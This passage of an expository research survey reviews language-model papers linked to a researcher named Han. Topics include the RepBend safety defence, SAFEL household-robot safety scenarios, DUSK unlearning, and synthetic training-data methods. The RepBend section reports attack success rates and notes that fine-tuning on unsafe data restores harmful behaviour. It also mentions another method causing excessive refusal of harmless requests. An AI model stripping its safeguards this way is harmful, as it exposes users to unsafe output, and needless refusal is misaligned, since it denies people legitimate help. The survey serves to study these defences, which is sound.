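Here $v_s$ is the difference between the two models' representations of safe text, and $v_u$ is the difference for unsafe text. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on safe text, and the second pushes it away on unsafe text. $C_u$ measures how similar the copy's representations of different unsafe prompts are. Raising it encourages the same kind of refusal for all of them. $D$ measures how far the copy's predictions on safe text have drifted from the original's, and this term protects the copy's general abilities. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms.

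RepBend reduced the average success rate of eight kinds of attack from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral 7B, and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3 8B. Its advantage over other methods was greatest when the attacker had access to the model's internals. When the attacker could only send prompts, an existing method called NPO did better, but it made the models refuse many more harmless requests. RepBend lowered average scores on general tasks by between one and two points.

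Yousefpour and colleagues found that a model treated with RepBend relearns harmful behaviour if someone fine-tunes it on unsafe data, which is the method's main limitation. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this, so RepBend protects open models much less than a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers. The results can also depend on careful tuning of the weights, and the team tested only fairly small open models.

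*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that plan the actions of household robots. Its framework, SAFEL, uses 942 scenarios written by GPT-4o and then checked by software and two expert annotators. In more than half, the user gives a plainly malicious command, which the model should refuse. In the others, an ordinary command carries a hidden danger, such as toasting a sandwich still in a flammable wrapper. As in NormLens, the circumstances make a normally harmless action wrong, but here the model should deal with the danger and then carry out the command.

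Of the 13 models, 12 refused between 83% and 99% of the malicious commands, and all 13 accepted every ordinary one. Planning was much harder, and even the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced a safe plan that worked in a simulation in only 44.75% of the ordinary scenarios. The most common error was a missing step, which accounted for 34 percentage points of o1's failures.

Some failures, however, were not dangerous. The models had to write their plans in PDDL, a formal planning language, and another 12 points of o1's failures were errors in using it, so the test also measures how well a model knows PDDL. Son and colleagues note that automatic checks can't guarantee that a scenario makes sense, and that the need for human review kept the dataset small. The models tested are also old now, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

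The third paper, *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), introduces a benchmark for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular documents from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The benchmark covers cases where those documents share facts with other sources. For example, a newspaper might demand the removal of its article about an earthquake that Wikipedia also covers. The model should lose the article's wording and anything found only there, but keep the facts that other sources also contain.

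The researchers invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each written in a different style. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more who appear nowhere else. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on all five documents, then tried to remove one document with nine unlearning methods, some of them variants of one another. For comparison, they trained another model without that document.

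The scores, out of 100, measure how closely a model's answers match the correct ones. On facts found only in the removed document, the original model scored 83.8 and the comparison model 5.2. After unlearning, scores ranged from 24.3 to 55.1, so every method left much of that information in the model. On the shared facts, the comparison model scored 98.3, but the nine methods scored between 33.5 and 74.0. Most methods suppressed the document's exact wording, and general abilities mostly declined only slightly.

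The experiment guaranteed some damage, because the team ran each method until its score on facts found only in the other documents fell below 70. Even then, no method had removed what it was supposed to, and running it longer would probably have damaged the shared facts further. Jeung and colleagues point out that invented profiles are simpler than real text, and that in real requests, what a model should forget may not be so neatly separated from what it should keep. Their benchmark also tests only the removal of whole documents, not single facts or people.

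## Training data for reasoning and knowledge at NVIDIA and Stanford, 2024–2026

On a research page from spring 2024, Han described the work at AI2 as teaching language models to be "safer and more knowledgeable" and expressed interest in "simple, intuitive, and scalable algorithms". WildGuard and related papers dealt with safety. From 2025, Han worked mainly on training data, first to improve models' reasoning and then to teach them new facts.

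It isn't clear where Han worked in the second half of 2024. That spring, Han announced a predoctoral post at AI2 starting in September. The dblp entry *Seungju Han 0002* ends the AI2 affiliation in 2024, so Han may have spent a few months in the post or never started it. By April 2025 Han was at NVIDIA, apparently as a research intern. Han entered Stanford's PhD programme that autumn, and Choi's Stanford page lists Han as a doctoral advisee. Han's CV of March 2024 lists a doctoral fellowship for 2024 to 2029 from the Korea Foundation for Advanced Studies, one of six the foundation awarded in computer science that year.

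Han was still at Stanford in July 2026. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) list 39 core contributors to a project at the South Korean company Upstage and 13 other contributors, including Han.

Han was also second author of the 2025 papers *MAPoRL*, about training several language models to work together, and *Verifying the Verifiers*, about models that check facts.

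### Retro-Search: cutting detours out of a model's reasoning

Han's main papers from this period are about synthetic training data. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and smaller models can learn to reason by training on these traces. But the traces contain a lot of waste, as when a model drops a promising idea too early or keeps checking an answer it has already found. In *Retro-Search*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) attribute both faults to unnecessary changes of direction, which models tend to mark with words such as "wait" or "alternatively".

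Their method goes back to each change of direction in a trace, bars the words that signaled it from the next step, and has a model continue from there, usually twice. If a continuation reaches the correct answer in fewer steps, it replaces the rest of the trace. The revising model can be much smaller than the one that wrote the trace. In the main experiments, a model with 32 billion parameters revised traces from one with 671 billion.

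Lu and colleagues made ten comparisons between models trained on revised and unrevised traces, each averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on revised traces shortened responses in all ten, by between 4% and 23%, which saves computation. Accuracy rose in seven and fell in three, so the gains in accuracy are less certain. Han was the second of eleven authors on this paper and the fourth of eleven on *Nemotron-CrossThink*, a paper from the same month in NVIDIA's Nemotron series.

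### Prismatic Synthesis: finding examples that teach something different

A model can write a million mathematics problems fairly easily, but many will be near-copies. Developers therefore try to vary synthetic data, for example by asking for problems suited to an invented person such as a nurse or a carpenter. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) studied which kind of variety helps a model answer unfamiliar questions. Han was one of three joint second authors, after the first author, Jaehun Jung of the University of Washington and NVIDIA.

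Their answer uses gradients. The gradient of a training example is a long list of numbers showing how the model's error on that example would change with each of its parameters. If $z$ is a training example and $z'$ a test question, a small training step on $z$ reduces the error on $z'$ roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients:

$$\Delta(z') \propto g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

Here $\Delta(z')$ is the reduction in error on the test question, and $g(z)$ and $g(z')$ are the two gradients. Training on an example therefore helps most with questions whose gradients point the same way. When the test questions are unknown, it makes sense to choose examples whose gradients point in many directions.

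The paper's measure of this variety, G-Vendi, takes four steps to calculate:

1. A small model with half a billion parameters computes the gradient of each example. It needs no special training for this.
2. The program scales each gradient to length one, so that only its direction counts, and compresses it to 1,024 numbers by a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.
3. It takes the dot products of all pairs of gradients and divides them by the number of examples, which gives a matrix $K$.
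4. It computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$. These show how much of the data lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

The score is then

$$\text{G-Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The sum is the same entropy formula as in Sem-Ent, and the exponential turns it into roughly a count of different gradient directions. If every example has the same gradient, the score is 1. If the examples form four equal groups with perpendicular gradients, the score is 4. With 70% of the examples in one group and 10% in each of the others, it drops to about 2.6.

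To test the measure, the team had a language model write 1.5 million examples each for mathematics and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. They drew about 300 training sets of differing variety from these examples and trained a model on each. Among sets of 100,000 mathematics examples, the rank correlation between G-Vendi and accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.90. The best alternative, which used large language models to list the skills each problem requires, reached 0.81. Models trained on 10,000 varied examples often outperformed those trained on 100,000 more uniform ones. But on new questions of the same kind as the training data, the amount of data mattered more than its variety.

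All the examples for a task came from the same process, which kept their quality about equal. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of variety, but the correlation may be weaker for ordinary datasets, where quality differs too.

Another experiment shows why variety of meaning isn't enough. The team made one set of problems with many kinds of reasoning but few invented people, and another with many people but few kinds of reasoning. Training on 10,000 problems from the first set led to a score of 54.8 on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for the second. The first set scored higher on G-Vendi, while the second scored higher on a similar measure that compared the meanings of the texts. Sem-Ent's focus on meaning was reasonable for a chatbot's small talk, but a problem about a nurse's tablets and one about a carpenter's planks may need exactly the same calculation.

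Prismatic Synthesis uses the gradients to build a dataset. It sorts the existing examples into clusters with similar gradients, has a language model write new examples, keeps only those that fall into the smaller clusters, and repeats the process. For mathematics, the team started with 94,000 problems and kept new ones from the smaller half of the clusters. A 32-billion-parameter model solved each problem three times, and the team kept the problem if at least two answers agreed. This produced a million problems with no human check of the answers.

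A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this data averaged 75.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek's model of the same size, which had learned from the 671-billion-parameter R1, averaged 72.8% and scored lower on six of the seven. The paper also claims the best results of any comparable model on six benchmarks, but its table shows the new model first on only four.

These models differ in more than the variety of their data, so a smaller comparison is better evidence for the method. Accuracy kept rising beyond 100,000 examples when the team generated problems with the gradient filter, but levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 without it, even when the team invented people for the problems.

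In the doctoral thesis *The Science of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Jung (2026) points out that this work and related methods, including Retro-Search, are limited because a researcher first has to guess which quality of the data matters. Gradient variety turned out to be a good guess for reasoning, but the method can't discover the next useful quality by itself.

### Synthetic Mixed Training: learning a set of documents by heart

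In his next first-author paper, Han returned to making models more knowledgeable. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer questions about records that weren't in its training data. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages for each question and the model reads them before answering. The hospital could also train the model on the records so that the model can answer from memory. A few hundred documents are too little text for this, so researchers use language models to write many new versions of them. In most earlier studies, models trained this way still did worse than models using RAG.

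In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (March 2026), Han, Kim and colleagues looked for a way to keep models improving as they train on more synthetic data. Han was the first of eight authors. Most of the experiments use QuaLITY, a benchmark with 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 stories of some 6,000 tokens each. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on up to 700 million tokens of synthetic text, about 400 times the combined length of the stories.

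They began with four existing kinds of synthetic data. One consists of questions and answers about the stories, with a short explanation in each answer. The other three are rewritten documents:

- Plain rephrasing has a model restate the story.
- EntiGraph picks out people, places and ideas and has the model write about how they are connected.
- Active Reading asks the model for study strategies that suit the story, then has it rewrite the story according to each one.

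None of the four matched RAG. When the 8B model wrote its own training data, questions and answers worked better than any of the documents, but their benefit also began to level off by 350 million tokens. Using a larger 70B model to generate the data made the documents more useful but barely improved the questions and answers. However, the 8B model wrote the questions in every experiment and the 70B model only answered them, so this didn't fully test what a stronger model could do. The best of these runs was still 4.6% behind RAG in relative terms.

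Han and colleagues suspected the documents were too repetitive. Rephrasing and Active Reading vary the style but repeat the same topics, while EntiGraph covers more topics in much the same style. Mixing the three kinds of document barely helped.

Mixing documents with question-answer pairs did help. With equal amounts of Active Reading documents and question-answer pairs, accuracy kept rising by about the same amount each time the data doubled. It matched RAG at 350 million tokens and passed it at 700 million, reaching 67.0%. Of the four proportions the team tried, equal parts worked best.

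The team proposes that the documents mostly teach facts, while the questions and answers mostly teach the model how to recall facts and reason with them. If so, questions on an unrelated subject should also help. The team kept the documents about the stories but replaced the questions with ones about medical records from another benchmark, LongHealth. This mix worked better than the documents alone. The comparison counts only tokens about the stories, so the mixed run had about twice as much training in total, but the extra training contained no facts about the stories. Questions about the stories worked better still, so they evidently teach some facts as well.

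A comparison of gradients, using the technique from Prismatic Synthesis, supports the same conclusion. Questions and answers from the two benchmarks had an average gradient similarity of at least 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. For questions and documents about the same material, the average was at most 0.26. This is weaker evidence than the medical experiment because some of the similarity may come from the shared question-and-answer format.

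### Focal Rewriting

Focal Rewriting makes the documents less repetitive by adding a clause to the instructions that tells the model to focus on a particular question. For example, a model whose strategy is just to write a timeline of the story will probably produce much the same one every time. If it is also asked to focus on why the captain lied about the fuel, the timeline has to cover what happened to the fuel, and a different question will lead to a different timeline. The questions come from the synthetic data the team already has, so the technique requires almost nothing extra. It is a good example of the simple, scalable methods Han had expressed interest in two years earlier.

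The new documents were more varied in both wording and meaning. Using a stronger model to write the documents did not make them more varied. Focal Rewriting improved accuracy mainly when the data exceeded about 100 times the length of the original stories.

With this addition, Llama answered 68.2% of the QuaLITY questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for the untrained model with RAG. The difference is 2.9 percentage points, or about 134 questions, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 4.4%.

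The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B and with two more benchmarks, LongHealth and FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents. They also gave the trained models passages through RAG.

| Benchmark | Model | RAG alone | Training alone | Training and RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaLITY | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuaLITY | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
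| LongHealth | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training alone beat RAG in five of the six settings, with an average relative gain of 2.6%. The exception was Qwen on FinanceBench, where RAG led by 3.3 points. Much of the average gain comes from Llama on FinanceBench, and without that setting it would be about 1.2%. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so Llama's gain and Qwen's loss there each amount to about seven questions at most. The team also trained at more than one learning rate and reported the better result, which slightly favours training. Overall, training on documents can probably now match RAG and sometimes beat it.

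The evidence for combining them is stronger. The combination scored highest in every setting, with an average relative gain of 9.1% over RAG alone. On LongHealth it added 10.3 points for Llama and 8.6 for Qwen. An organisation that already uses RAG could gain from training its model too, if it can afford to.

### Costs and limits

Han and colleagues estimate the computation needed as

$$C \approx 2MD + 6ND$$

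Here $M$ is the number of parameters in the model that writes the data, $N$ the number in the model being trained, and $D$ the number of synthetic tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Training on a token takes about six: two to process it and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

For the largest run, $M$ is 70 billion, $N$ is 8 billion and $D$ is 700 million. Writing the data takes $9.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations and training takes $3.4 \times 10^{19}$, so writing accounts for about three quarters of the operations. The total, $1.3 \times 10^{20}$, would take one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor 18.5 hours at its theoretical top speed.

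The paper calls this a crude estimate that excludes overhead, so the real figure must be higher. Processors seldom run at top speed, and the formula omits the work of reading the source document before each rewrite. It also counts one pass through the training data, while the team's settings specify two. Even several times the estimate would be a modest cost for a company, but the company would also have to pay for answering questions and retrain when its documents changed.

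Larger models seem to need less synthetic data. The team estimated that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters would need synthetic text 102 times the length of the stories to match RAG on QuaLITY, while one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times their length. Both figures are extrapolations from runs that stopped at about 50 times. The main experiments used 8-billion-parameter models, and Han and colleagues say small models stand to gain the most from such training. It may do less for the much larger models that companies use.

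Training on new material can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. To limit this, the team made ordinary web text a tenth of the training data, but left a fuller study of forgetting for later. Deliberately removing information is also harder after training than with RAG, where an organisation can delete a document from the collection. Once a model has learned the document, its owner has to rely on unlearning, which worked poorly in the DUSK tests.
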